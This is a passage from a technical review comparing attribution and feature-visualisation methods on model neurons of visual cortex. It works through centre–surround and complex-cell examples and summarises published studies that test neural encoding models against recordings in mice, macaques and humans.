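Real V1 cells behave roughly like this. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, recorded from 352 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques and showed each one patches of drifting grating of increasing size. Responses typically rose with patch size, then fell as the patch spread into the surround. Of the 305 cells whose receptive fields they could measure, 260 lost more than 10% of their peak response. The researchers concluded that the surround divides the response to the centre. The illustrative cell's response to the centre alone is 4/5, or 0.8, and adding the surround lowers it by 17%. The cell does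 not respond to the surround alone, which is a simplification. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* uses a similar formula but reports that surround stimuli alone evoked a small response in some cells.

### Five methods, five pairs of scores

The inputs to be scored are the two drives, $c$ and $s$. The gradient comes from differentiating the formula:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial c}=\frac{2c(1+s^2)}{(1+c^2+s^2)^2}=\frac{8}{36},\qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial s}=\frac{-2c^2s}{(1+c^2+s^2)^2}=-\frac{8}{36}.$$

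Gradient times input multiplies these by 2 and 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero follows the line $c=2\alpha$, $s=\alpha$, so the surround's score is

$$R_s=-\int_0^1\frac{8\alpha^3}{(1+5\alpha^2)^2}\,d\alpha=-\frac{4}{25}\Bigl(\ln 6-\frac56\Bigr)=-0.153 .$$

The centre's score is the rest of the response, $0.667+0.153=0.820$.

Occlusion and Shapley values depend only on the responses with each drive present or absent. The response is 0 with neither drive, 0.8 with the centre alone, 0 with the surround alone and 0.667 with both. For occlusion, removing the centre lowers the response by 0.667, and removing the surround raises it by 0.133. For Shapley values, the centre adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.667 if second, an average of 0.733. The surround adds 0 if it comes first and −0.133 if second, an average of −0.067.

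| Method | Centre | Surround | Sum | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.222 | −0.222 | 0 | Change in response per unit of extra drive |
| Gradient times input | 0.444 | −0.222 | 0.222 | Change in response per proportional increase in a drive |
| Integrated gradients | 0.820 | −0.153 | 0.667 | Share of the response as both drives grow from zero together |
| Occlusion | 0.667 | −0.133 | 0.533 | Effect of removing one drive and leaving the other |
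| Shapley values | 0.733 | −0.067 | 0.667 | Average effect of adding a drive, over both orders |

All five methods indicate that the centre excites the cell and the surround suppresses it, but they differ on how much the surround matters. The surround matters as much as the centre according to the gradient, and one eleventh as much according to Shapley values.

Only integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the response. The gradient's sum happens to be exactly zero for the numbers chosen. The sum for gradient times input, 0.222, is the rate at which the response grows when both drives rise in proportion, as they would if the experimenter raised the contrast of the whole image. The rate is low because the cell is already close to its maximum response.

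Occlusion's sum has a more basic problem, because no two scores can correctly predict the effect of every possible removal. To predict the effect of removing each drive alone, the scores must be 0.667 and −0.133, which add up to 0.533, but removing both drives lowers the response by 0.667. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare can correctly predict the effects of removals of every size unless the model is linear, because one number per input cannot describe how inputs interact.

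The missing 0.133 is the interaction between the centre and the surround. The surround has no effect by itself but reduces the response by 0.133 when the centre is active. Occlusion subtracts the full 0.133 from both scores. The Shapley method subtracts half from each, which is why the centre gets 0.733 instead of 0.8.

Integrated gradients gives the centre 0.820, more than the cell's response to the centre alone. Suppression keeps the cell further from its ceiling, so late on the path, extra centre drive adds more with the surround present than without it. The effect is much larger when both drives are multiplied by ten. The response is then 0.798, occlusion gives (0.798, −0.199), and integrated gradients gives (1.633, −0.835), so the centre's score is well above the highest rate the cell can reach. The arithmetic is correct, but an integrated-gradients score doesn't measure how many spikes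 would disappear if the experimenter covered the centre.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients on the basis of a list of reasonable requirements. One of these is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving the size and sign of a score their meaning. But completeness alone does not determine the scores for the illustrative cell, because any pair of the form $(a,\,0.667-a)$ satisfies it. Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice by proving that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

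Shapley values average over several paths and meet the same requirements. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the input that limits it, while Shapley values attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### Lost signs and shifted baselines

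Some heatmaps keep only positive evidence. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and Ancona and colleagues note that another method, deep Taylor decomposition, assumes that the input contains no negative evidence. Setting negative values to zero turns the integrated gradients scores into (0.820, 0). A cell with no surround, $r=c^2/(1+c^2)$, gets (0.800, 0). After the usual rescaling to the brightest point, the two maps are identical, so the suppression that Cavanaugh and colleagues found in most of their V1 cells is no longer visible. Taking absolute values instead turns the gradient's map into (0.222, 0.222), which makes the surround look like a second source of excitation.

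Keeping the sign of an attribution score is useful only if the sign is correct. Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested on a large photograph classifier were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower its output. The sign is easy to get right for the illustrative cell.

The baseline matters at least as much as the choice of method. If integrated gradients starts from the centre alone, $(2,0)$, the centre scores 0 and the surround −0.133. If it starts from the surround alone, $(0,1)$, the scores are 0.667 and 0. With a baseline of $(2,2)$, where the surround drive is stronger than in the image, the surround scores +0.222. The surround is still suppressive, but its score is positive because the image suppresses the cell less than the baseline does. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which replacing a zero baseline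 with the mean input could reverse the sign of most features' scores. They don't count this as a failure as long as the researcher states the baseline, and this example supports their view.

### A complex cell and its many best images

A different formula causes trouble for activation maximisation. The standard account of a V1 complex cell is the energy model, which Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, developed for moving patterns. For still images it is

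$$r=(g_1\cdot x)^2+(g_2\cdot x)^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the image and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are two striped filters, identical except that the stripes of one are a quarter of a cycle out of step with those of the other. Squaring and adding the two outputs makes the response independent of the phase of a grating, that is, of where its light and dark bars fall. A white bar on black and a black bar on white also give the same response. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes this tolerance of phase as a property that separates complex cells from simple cells, which respond only when light and dark fall in the right places.

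The gradient of the energy model is

$$\nabla r=2(g_1\cdot x)\,g_1+2(g_2\cdot x)\,g_2 .$$

For a blank image, coded as zero, both products and the gradient are zero. The saliency map is then empty, even though a grating in the same place would drive the cell strongly. For the same reason, a gradient-based search for the most exciting image has to start from something other than a blank, such as the random noise that Karantzas and colleagues used.

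Suppose for simplicity that $g_1$ and $g_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other as lists of pixel values. Every image of the form

$$x_\theta=\cos\theta\,g_1+\sin\theta\,g_2$$

then has length 1 and produces a response of $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$, the highest that any image of that length can reach. There is a whole circle of most exciting images, one for each phase. A gradient step stretches the $g_1$ and $g_2$ parts of the image by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes during the search. The phase of the finished image is simply the phase that happened to be in the starting noise.

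The complex cell's response stays at 1 when one of these images shifts by a quarter of a cycle. If the cell were matching the image against the scene as a template, it would not respond after that shift. The image alone could easily be mistaken for such a template, and a simple cell with the single filter $g_1$ can have exactly the same most exciting image. *Maximally Informative “Stimulus Energies” in the Analysis of Neural Responses* makes the general point that one direction in the space of images is inadequate to describe a complex cell. Repeating the search from different noise would expose the mistake, because the stripes would appear in a different position each time.

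The difficulty probably extends beyond V1. According to *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex*, the two features that matter most to a V4 neuron often form a similar pair, one symmetric and one antisymmetric. The paper explains that such a pair also tolerates small shifts in position because an edge is roughly the difference between two slightly displaced bars.

Heatmaps of the complex cell have a milder version of the same problem. For the image $x_\theta$, integrated gradients from a blank gives each pixel a score equal to its squared value. The scores add up to 1, as they should, and form bright stripes with dark gaps. Shifting the grating by a quarter of a cycle moves the stripes into the gaps but doesn't change the response. Each map is faithful to the model for its own image, but neither shows this invariance. Averaging the maps over all phases blurs the stripes into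 the outline of the receptive field.

### Ranking the methods after naming the question

For both cells, the exact formula determines a single correct map only once someone has specified what the scores are for. One way to specify this is with infidelity, a measure Sarpong and Commey take from Yeh and colleagues. The researcher picks a set of changes to the input, uses the scores to predict how each change will affect the output, and averages the squared errors. For a given set of changes, one list of scores usually gives the lowest average.

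If the test for the centre–surround cell removes the centre, the surround and then both, with equal weight, the best scores are (0.711, −0.089). Each of the three predictions is still off by 0.044. None of the five methods gives these scores, but Shapley values come closest, followed by occlusion and integrated gradients. If the test includes only the two single removals, occlusion is perfect. For very small changes in the drives, the gradient is best. Shapley values, occlusion or the gradient could therefore rank first on this cell, depending on which changes a benchmark tests.

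Still, some scores are wrong whatever the question, such as credit for an input that the model ignores. If the illustrative cell had a third input that did not appear in its formula, all five methods in the table would give that input a score of exactly zero. Guided backpropagation can give an ignored input a nonzero score. Suppose a network sends one input through two ReLUs and subtracts one result from the other, so that the output is always 0. The ordinary gradient is zero because the two routes cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative route, so it gives a positive input a score of 1.

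Scores that change when the function does not are also hard to defend. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote one function as two different networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The difference between DeepLIFT's scores might be acceptable in a study of the networks' wiring, but it is not acceptable in a study of which parts of an image drive a neuron.

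Numerical approximation can also make a method's scores wrong. Integrated gradients is computed by replacing an integral with a sum over steps. With a single step at the input, it reduces to gradient times input, so the illustrative cell would get (0.444, −0.222) instead of (0.820, −0.153). With ten steps, the scores total 0.671, against a true value of 0.667. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 steps for real networks and checking that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. Formula neurons are well suited to catching these errors because the correct scores are known exactly.

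However, a score that looks like an error can be a correct measure of something else. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) criticise a method that gives a hidden unit a score of +1 when the unit's value has fallen to −1 and lowered the output. They consider the sign plainly wrong, but it is right as a measure of sensitivity, because raising the unit would raise the output.

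The rule about ignored inputs has an exception. One version of Shapley values treats a missing pixel as unknown and averages the output over images that agree with the known pixels. If an ignored pixel always matches one that the model uses, knowing either is as good as knowing both, so each gets half the credit. Photographs come close to this case because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. These scores correctly describe what the pixels reveal about the response, so the rule is guaranteed only for questions about what the model computes.

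An attribution score near zero can be correct for the model and still mislead about the animal. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a model with built-in division to V1 recordings, using images that were fully visible over only about 1 degree, little more than the average size of the cells' central regions. The fitted model showed no significant surround suppression. A score near zero for its surround would therefore describe the model accurately but would be wrong for most of the V1 cells that Cavanaugh and colleagues measured.

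## Model neurons compared with recorded cells on classical test stimuli

An experimenter can check whether a fitted model shares a known property of a cell, such as surround suppression, by showing the same test patterns to the animal and the model and comparing the responses. Known-answer tests of attribution depend on this comparison. Suppose a V1 cell responds best to vertical gratings but its model responds best to oblique ones. A heatmap that highlights oblique edges may then be faithful to the model, but anyone who checks it against the cell's recorded tuning curve will blame the attribution method for the model's error.

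### Orientation and position in mouse cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, made this comparison for about 30,000 neurons, but in mice. They first trained one network on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept this shared network fixed and fitted only the readout and two components that correct for eye position and behaviour. The training included no gratings, dots or other laboratory patterns. The recordings used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein inside the cell brightens when the cell is active.

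The team then showed three new mice two kinds of artificial stimulus and ran the same stimuli through the models. They used drifting noise patterns to find each neuron's preferred orientation and direction of motion. To find its preferred position, they flashed blurred dots, averaged the dot images that preceded a response, and located the peak of that average.

Among the 11% of neurons with the sharpest orientation tuning in the model (a selectivity index above 0.5), the median difference between the recorded and predicted preferred orientations was 4 degrees. With a threshold of 0.3, which 43% of neurons passed, it was 7 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for random guessing. The recorded and predicted selectivity indices for orientation and direction also agreed closely. For neurons with strong position tuning in the model, the median error was about 2 degrees of visual angle, but the dots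 did not produce strong position tuning in most neurons.

The thresholds exclude more than half of the neurons, which is partly reasonable because a preferred angle means little for a cell that responds almost equally to all angles. However, the team applied the thresholds to the model's selectivity, so the angle comparison would leave out a cell that is sharply tuned in the animal but untuned in the model. The only evidence that such cells are few is the agreement between the selectivity indices. The position error would also be far too large for macaque V1, where the receptive fields along one of Cadena and colleagues' probes together covered only about 2 degrees.

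Wang, Fahey and colleagues conclude that experimenters can measure tuning in a validated model and save recording time for other purposes. A tuning curve measured in the model can only test whether an attribution method's heatmap is faithful to that model.

*The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (Qiu, Schmors and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the axons that carry signals from the mouse retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. A model trained on natural movies closely matched the axons' recorded preferred directions and orientations for moving bars. The team also used the model to predict which axons signal an approaching object, but they call these predictions hypotheses because they have not yet recorded responses to approaching objects.

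### Shape, texture and solid form in macaque V4

Recordings that would allow the same comparison in macaque V1 have existed for years. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg, 2019) modelled 355 V1 neurons from public data that included responses to photographs and gratings. It used the gratings only to sort the neurons into orientation-selective cells and others, and trained and tested the model on 270 photographs. The model predicted both groups well, but this doesn't show whether the model neurons prefer the same orientations as the recorded cells.

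*Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing model of V4 on other laboratories' stimuli and compared its responses with those laboratories' published results. The model comes from *Large-scale calcium imaging reveals a systematic V4 map for encoding natural scenes* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which imaged the surface of V4 in three macaques as each viewed 17,000 to 20,000 photographs. Each pixel of the cortical images covers a patch about 0.1 millimetres wide and pools the signals of roughly 100 neurons. On new photographs, the model reached 73.1% of the highest correlation that the noise allowed.

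Wang, Lee and colleagues also checked the model against new recordings. They grouped the patches by the photographs that the model predicted would excite them most, then showed two of the monkeys 16 photographs for each group. The measured preferences agreed with the predicted ones for 77.9% of the map in one monkey and 87.3% in the other. Individual neurons followed the map less closely. When the team recorded single cells through a microscope, the average of all cells in a small field correlated with the pooled signal at about 0.75, while single cells correlated with it at about 0.3.

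Bian and colleagues first presented the model with outline shapes and photographed textures, following single-cell recordings by Kim, Bair and Pasupathy. If $R_T$ and $R_S$ are a patch's mean predicted responses to textures and to shapes, the texture preference index is

$$\mathrm{TPI}=\frac{R_T-R_S}{R_T+R_S}.$$

Its average over 3,048 patches was −0.15, a slight preference for shapes. A second index compares how much the response varies within each set of images. On that measure more patches were sensitive to texture, whereas Kim and colleagues had found more cells sensitive to shape. (The printed formula for the second index gives positive values to shape-sensitive patches, while the text treats positive values as sensitivity to texture. Its correlation of 0.83 with the TPI fits the text.)

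The next test concerned solid form. Following recordings by Srinath and colleagues, the team rendered about 30,000 images of shaded solid objects and made flat versions with the same outlines. With $R_{3D}$ and $R_{2D}$ as a patch's best responses to the solid and flat versions, the solid–flat index is

$$\mathrm{SFI}=\frac{R_{3D}-R_{2D}}{\max(R_{3D},R_{2D})}.$$

In the model, patches with similar preferences lay close together, as Srinath and colleagues had found in macaques. But the model's index values were skewed towards the flat end, while the recorded values were roughly normally distributed.

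These mismatches have at least three possible explanations. A patch that pools 100 cells can behave differently from any one of them. The stimuli also differed, because Kim and colleagues had not published their exact set of shapes. Finally, the model was fitted to photographs and may be wrong about isolated shapes on a plain background. Only recordings from the same patches with the same stimuli could distinguish these explanations.

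The remaining results are predictions with no recordings to compare them with. Patches that preferred shapes to textures also tended to prefer solids to flat surfaces. The correlation between the two indices was −0.35 with stimuli like Srinath and colleagues' and averaged about −0.59 across lighting directions when the flat versions included noise and blobs. When the objects had textured surfaces, it averaged −0.65. Adding texture to the shading reversed the sign of the solid–flat index in 787 of the 3,048 patches (26%). Most patches responded almost equally to photographs of objects and to scrambled versions that kept only the local texture.

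Indices of this kind can be misleading when responses are weak. One of the paper's example patches has an average solid–flat index of −0.78, which suggests a strong preference for flat surfaces, but it hardly responded to either version. Its responses to those stimuli were all between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for its preferred photographs. The index hides this because it divides by the larger response. Bian and colleagues doubt that the plain stimuli establish a real preference in this case.

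### Accepted selectivity of human brain areas

The accepted selectivity of a whole brain area is a coarser kind of known answer. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts human fMRI responses to video, sound and text. The paper reports that when standard experiments for locating specialised brain areas were run on the model, it reproduced a variety of classic findings from real participants. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) tested the model on an experiment in which people viewed charts. The model predicted the correct direction for 11 of 14 reported effects, compared with about seven expected by chance.

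Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tested whether activation maximisation on this model recovers what neuroscientists already accept about seven visual areas. They adjusted a still greyscale image to maximise

$$\bar y_{\text{target}}-\bar y_{\text{elsewhere}}-0.001\,\lVert S\rVert^2,$$

where the first two terms are the mean predicted activity inside and outside the target area, and $S$ is the list of the image's spatial-frequency components. Without the second term, the search tended to find images that excited many areas at once. They ran it from five starting points for each area. The table gives predicted activity for the best run, in standardised units.

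| Target area | Accepted selectivity | Optimised image | Activity in target | Highest activity in another of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense small edges | 0.155 | 0.123 (V2) |
| V2 | Contours, textures | Much like V1 | 0.138 | 0.158 (V1) |
| V3 | Contours, textures | Larger-scale pattern | 0.179 | 0.251 (V4) |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes | Larger curves | 0.292 | 0.144 (face area) |
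| Middle temporal area | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 | 0.152 (face area) |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eyes, noses, mouths | 0.339 | 0.189 (middle temporal) |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes, buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 | 0.132 (V4) |

The face result is the most convincing, although the researchers replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face they had ever produced. They also judged the resemblance themselves, whereas Casper and colleagues had people choose from eight options. The streaks for the motion area are plausible, because still photographs that imply motion also activate this area in people. The images for V2 and V3 excited a neighbouring area more than their target. The researchers do not interpret the straight lines for the place area as scenes.

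The unclear place-area result could mean that activation maximisation failed, or that the model never learned the area's preference for scenes. Showing the model photographs of scenes and of other things would help to distinguish these explanations, because that test involves no synthesised image. If the model's place area clearly preferred scenes, then activation maximisation failed. For faces, the model predicted about four times as much activity for the optimised image as for a real photograph (0.339 against 0.080), but Bladon and Bent did not show any of their images to people in a scanner, so it is unknown how cortex would respond to them.

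### Weaker predictions for unfamiliar images

Gratings and silhouettes look very different from photographs, so all of these tests rely on the model's predictions for unfamiliar images. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, found that predictions can deteriorate badly even when the images differ much less than this. Their dataset, MacaqueITBench, contains responses from seven monkeys to 8,233 photographs, recorded over 109 sessions from 640 electrodes, most of them in IT. The team predicted these responses by ridge regression from eight pretrained networks.

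For each session they ranked the photographs by hue, saturation, intensity, contrast or colour temperature. They withheld the top quarter, the bottom quarter or a middle band and fitted the model to the rest, which made 15 splits per session. For comparison, they also withheld a random quarter. The score is the squared correlation on the withheld photographs, corrected for noise and divided by the squared correlation on the random quarter. With the top quarter withheld, the score ranged from 0.20 (a vision transformer, for high saturation) to 0.66 (the network CLIP, for high colour temperature). A score of 0.20 means that the correlation fell to about 45% of its value on the random quarter.

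The team also looked for a way to anticipate the loss. If $u_j$ and $v_k$ are a pretrained network's feature lists for the $n$ test images and the training images, they compute

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_k\left(1-\frac{u_j\cdot v_k}{\lVert u_j\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right),$$

the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image. Predictions were worse at larger distances, with a rank correlation of −0.45 across the 15 kinds of split. An experimenter could calculate $D$ for a set of gratings before trusting a model's response to them. A correlation of this size makes it a rough warning, though, and it cannot indicate which individual predictions are wrong.

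Larger changes in image type also worsen predictions in V4. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, fitted models to recordings made with rendered objects on photographic backgrounds. On new images of the same kind, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was above 0.6 at 85% of recording sites. On abstract patterns that an earlier experiment had synthesised for these sites, it was above 0.6 at only 38% of sites and below 0.4 at 40%. Fitting to the abstract patterns instead improved predictions for those patterns, but the resulting model was almost useless for the rendered objects. Adding gratings to the training data may therefore improve a model's predictions for gratings without giving a better account of the cell.

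The losses in human fMRI were smaller. The share of explainable variance that Gifford and colleagues' models captured fell from 78% on photographs to 61% on artificial images in V1, and from 53% to 39% in V4. The choice of images can also change which model predicts best. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, AlexNet predicted the early visual areas better than a vision transformer did on natural images but worse on artificial ones.

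The 4-degree error in mice looks much better than these figures. This may be partly because the mouse model learned its features from neural recordings, while Madan and colleagues fitted only a readout, which they list as a limitation. Preferred orientation is also easier to match, since a model that predicts half the true response at every angle still gets it exactly right. With 16 minutes of video data from a new mouse, Wang, Fahey and colleagues reached a median correlation of just over 0.55 of the possible maximum for drifting striped patches, so a model can match preferred angles well and still make sizeable errors in the responses.

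### What a matching tuning curve leaves untested

Two different cells can have orientation tuning curves of the same shape. One example is the complex cell from the energy model and a simple cell that uses only the first of its two filters, sets negative outputs to zero and squares the rest. If a drifting grating at angle $\theta$ drives each filter with amplitude $A(\theta)$, the complex cell responds steadily with $A(\theta)^2$, and the simple cell's response averages $A(\theta)^2/4$. The two curves therefore peak at the same angle and have the same width and selectivity index.

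The simple and complex cells respond differently to a stationary grating. If the grating's light bars line up exactly with the first filter's dark bars, the simple cell does not respond and the complex cell responds fully. A model that had learned the simple cell instead of the complex one would still pass the orientation test, but its gradient map for this grating would be blank, while a correct model's map would show stripes.

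More tuning curves would narrow the possibilities only slowly. Karantzas and colleagues' V1 model takes images of 93 by 93 pixels, so a tuning curve with 12 angles checks its output at 12 points in a space of 8,649 dimensions. A model that matches recorded cells on small, high-contrast gratings could still lack a surround or respond wrongly at low contrast. The sign reversals in the V4 model suggest that a preference measured with one kind of surface may not hold for another. Most attribution studies explain responses to photographs, where all of these properties vary at once.

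Some tuning results are also easier than others to turn into a known answer. Preferred position is the easiest, because a heatmap gives a score to each position, and high scores far outside the recorded receptive field need an explanation. A heatmap of a photograph has no single orientation, so a tester must choose how to derive an angle from it before comparing that angle with the cell's preferred one.

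## Synthetic images from the models shown back to monkeys

Gratings and silhouettes test a model only on patterns that an experimenter thought to try. In a closed-loop test, the experimenter instead uses the model to synthesise an image predicted to drive a neuron unusually hard, shows it to the same animal and records the response. Activation maximisation thus makes a definite prediction, which the recorded response can show to be wrong.

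### Record, fit, synthesise and show again

*Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) introduced this approach to macaque V4. According to Ren and Bashivan, who later reused the recordings, three monkeys viewed 640 grey-scale pictures of rendered objects on natural backgrounds, each shown 31 to 51 times. The 2019 team modelled each recording site's responses from AlexNet's activity. They then synthesised some images to drive one site as hard as possible, and others to drive one site while keeping responses at the other sites low.

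The synthetic images drove V4 sites beyond their naturally occurring firing levels. They also gave Bashivan and colleagues imperfect but largely independent control over sites with overlapping receptive fields. Independent control is the stricter test, because an image with strong contrast in the right place might excite every site at once but could not excite one and leave its neighbours quiet. Ren and Bashivan's models, fitted to rendered objects, poorly predicted responses to these same abstract patterns. Raising a site's firing may therefore require a less accurate model than predicting its responses to many different synthetic images.

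A recording site of this kind pools several cells. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, ran the procedure on single V4 neurons. Their silicon probe does not stay in the brain, so they had to complete the whole loop in one day:

1. In the first session, the monkey viewed about 7,500 photographs once each and 75 test photographs 20 times each.
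2. The team fitted a readout for each neuron on a fixed robust ResNet50, using images of only 80 by 80 pixels to save time, and picked the six neurons that the model predicted best.
3. For each of these neurons, they synthesised a most exciting image by gradient ascent with limited contrast.
4. As controls, they ran 5,000 unused photographs through the model and kept the seven crops with the highest predicted responses, matched to the synthetic image in size, position and contrast.
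5. In the second session, they showed each neuron its own synthetic image and controls, along with those of the other neurons. They used spike shapes and responses to repeated photographs to confirm that they were still recording the same cells.

The results cover 55 neurons from 24 sessions with one monkey. On average, a neuron responded more to its own synthetic image than to its seven controls or to the images made for other neurons ($p < 10^{-7}$ for both comparisons). These comparisons use responses scaled to each neuron's maximum. Predicted and recorded firing rates did not always match in absolute size, probably because some neurons' firing drifted slowly during the day.

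The model predicted responses to the synthetic images and matched crops as well as it did responses to full photographs, with an average correlation of 0.61 for both. This is surprisingly good, given that Ren and Bashivan found a large loss of accuracy on synthetic images. It may be partly because Willeke and colleagues tested only the best-predicted neurons and included natural crops in the comparison. Across all the neurons they recorded, the average correlation on photographs was 0.43.

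The controls also have a weakness, because they were selected using the predictions of the model under test. If the model underpredicted a neuron's response to a crop that the neuron strongly prefers, that crop would not be among the seven. The experiment shows that the synthetic image drives the neuron more strongly than the crops the model ranked highest from 5,000 photographs, but a better natural image may exist.

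Willeke and colleagues recorded 1,244 neurons in two monkeys and based their broader conclusions on synthetic images for 889 of them. Neurons along the same probe tended to have similar most exciting images. When 25 people compared nine images from one session with nine from different sessions, they judged the single-session set more alike 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The images fell into 17 groups, including fur-like textures, grids and eye-like shapes. The team noticed that they closely resembled the features of InceptionV1, an image classifier.

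The journal eLife published the paper with an assessment from its editors and reviewers, who consider the evidence generally solid but want more controls, particularly on why neurons resemble each other and how far the results depend on modelling choices. Imperfect spike sorting could conceivably cause some of the resemblance, because spikes that leak from one cell's record into another's would make their images more alike. The second concern applies to the likeness to InceptionV1, because the team made every image by following gradients through another classifier trained on photographs. Some likeness would therefore be expected even if V4 cells and InceptionV1 had less in common than the pictures suggest.

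### Neurons with an exciting and a suppressing feature

A most exciting image shows only what raises a neuron's firing. Karantzas and colleagues also searched for what lowers it. For each neuron above their accuracy threshold of 0.4, they calculated the skewness of its predicted responses to photographs, which is high if the neuron responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few. They classed 315 of the 443 V1 neurons and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons as non-sparse because their skewness was below 2. Skewness varied continuously, so this cut-off is a convenience. Non-sparse neurons tended to have higher resting rates, so an image could lower their firing further.

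For these neurons, the ten photographs with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another about as much as the ten with the highest. The team measured resemblance with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of image similarity. Simulated V1 cells behaved differently. A simple cell's least exciting photographs shared its preferred orientation but had light and dark in the wrong places, and a complex cell's had nothing obvious in common.

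An invented neuron shows what a search for excitation alone would miss. Suppose its response in spikes per second is

$$r=10+20p-8q ,$$

where $p$ and $q$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly the image contains a curve and a grid. The resting rate is 10. Activation maximisation gives a curve with no grid, which produces a response of 30. It gives the same image for a second neuron that is suppressed by dots instead of grids, because a curve without dots looks just like a curve without a grid. Nothing in the most exciting image identifies the suppressing feature, which is one of the two features that define the cell.

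Attribution methods that keep only positive scores would also miss it, and would return an empty map for a photograph with a grid but no curve.

The suppressing feature also helps to predict responses to ordinary images. Karantzas and colleagues scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to a neuron's most activating image and to its least activating image. A linear fit to these two scores explained on average 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of non-sparse V4 neurons. The figure fell to 4% when random images replaced both reference images, and it also fell when only one was replaced. For sparse neurons, replacing the least activating image made little difference. The two features are an incomplete description even of the non-sparse neurons, since about three quarters of the variance remains unexplained.

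Most of this evidence comes from the models. The check in the animals used only test photographs that the monkeys had already seen during the recordings. For each neuron, the team checked where the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses ranked in the recorded responses. In non-sparse neurons, the photograph with the highest prediction ranked high, and the one with the lowest prediction produced a response below the resting rate. In sparse neurons, the model identified a strongly exciting photograph but not one that produced a weak response, since the recorded ranks of the photographs with the lowest predictions were spread almost evenly over the whole range.

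The team did not show the monkeys the synthesised least exciting images, and they list the reliance on models as their main limitation. They cite recordings of pooled V4 activity by Gondur and colleagues, which also found both preferred and anti-preferred stimuli. The eLife assessment of Karantzas and colleagues calls the evidence for dual-feature selectivity compelling and praises the work as a way to generate concrete hypotheses. That the synthesised images suppress activity remains a hypothesis until someone tests them in an animal. The results may be less clear than they were for exciting images, because preliminary work in IT found it harder to lower activity on demand than to raise it.

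### Small changes to ordinary photographs

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested whether small changes to a photograph could raise activity at chosen IT sites without disturbing others (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*). On the first day they recorded responses to 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, typically from about ten multi-unit sites. Overnight they fitted a robust ResNet50 to the recordings and used it to alter a new set of photographs. On the second day they showed the original and altered versions. They ran six such experiments in three monkeys.

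If $\Delta$ is the list of changes in response across $n$ sites, and $\hat u$ is a list of length 1 that gives the intended pattern of change, the intended and unintended effects are

$$\mathrm{DM}=\Delta\cdot\hat u,\qquad \mathrm{DOM}=\frac{\lVert \Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\rVert}{\sqrt{n-1}} .$$

The unit, σ, is the standard deviation of the responses to ordinary photographs, adjusted for correlations between sites. The usual range from lowest to highest response is about 4σ. If the goal is to raise one site out of ten, and that site rises by 3σ while each of the other nine changes by 1σ, then DM is 3 and DOM is 1.

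In one experiment, the team targeted three sites in turn, using 50 photographs. The targeted sites' responses rose by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, while the other sites' responses changed little. The first site responded to the original photographs with 54 to 294 spikes per second and to the altered ones with an average of 514. The third site's responses ranged from 27 to 164 for the originals and averaged 152 for the altered photographs, so even a 3.5σ increase left the average within the original range.

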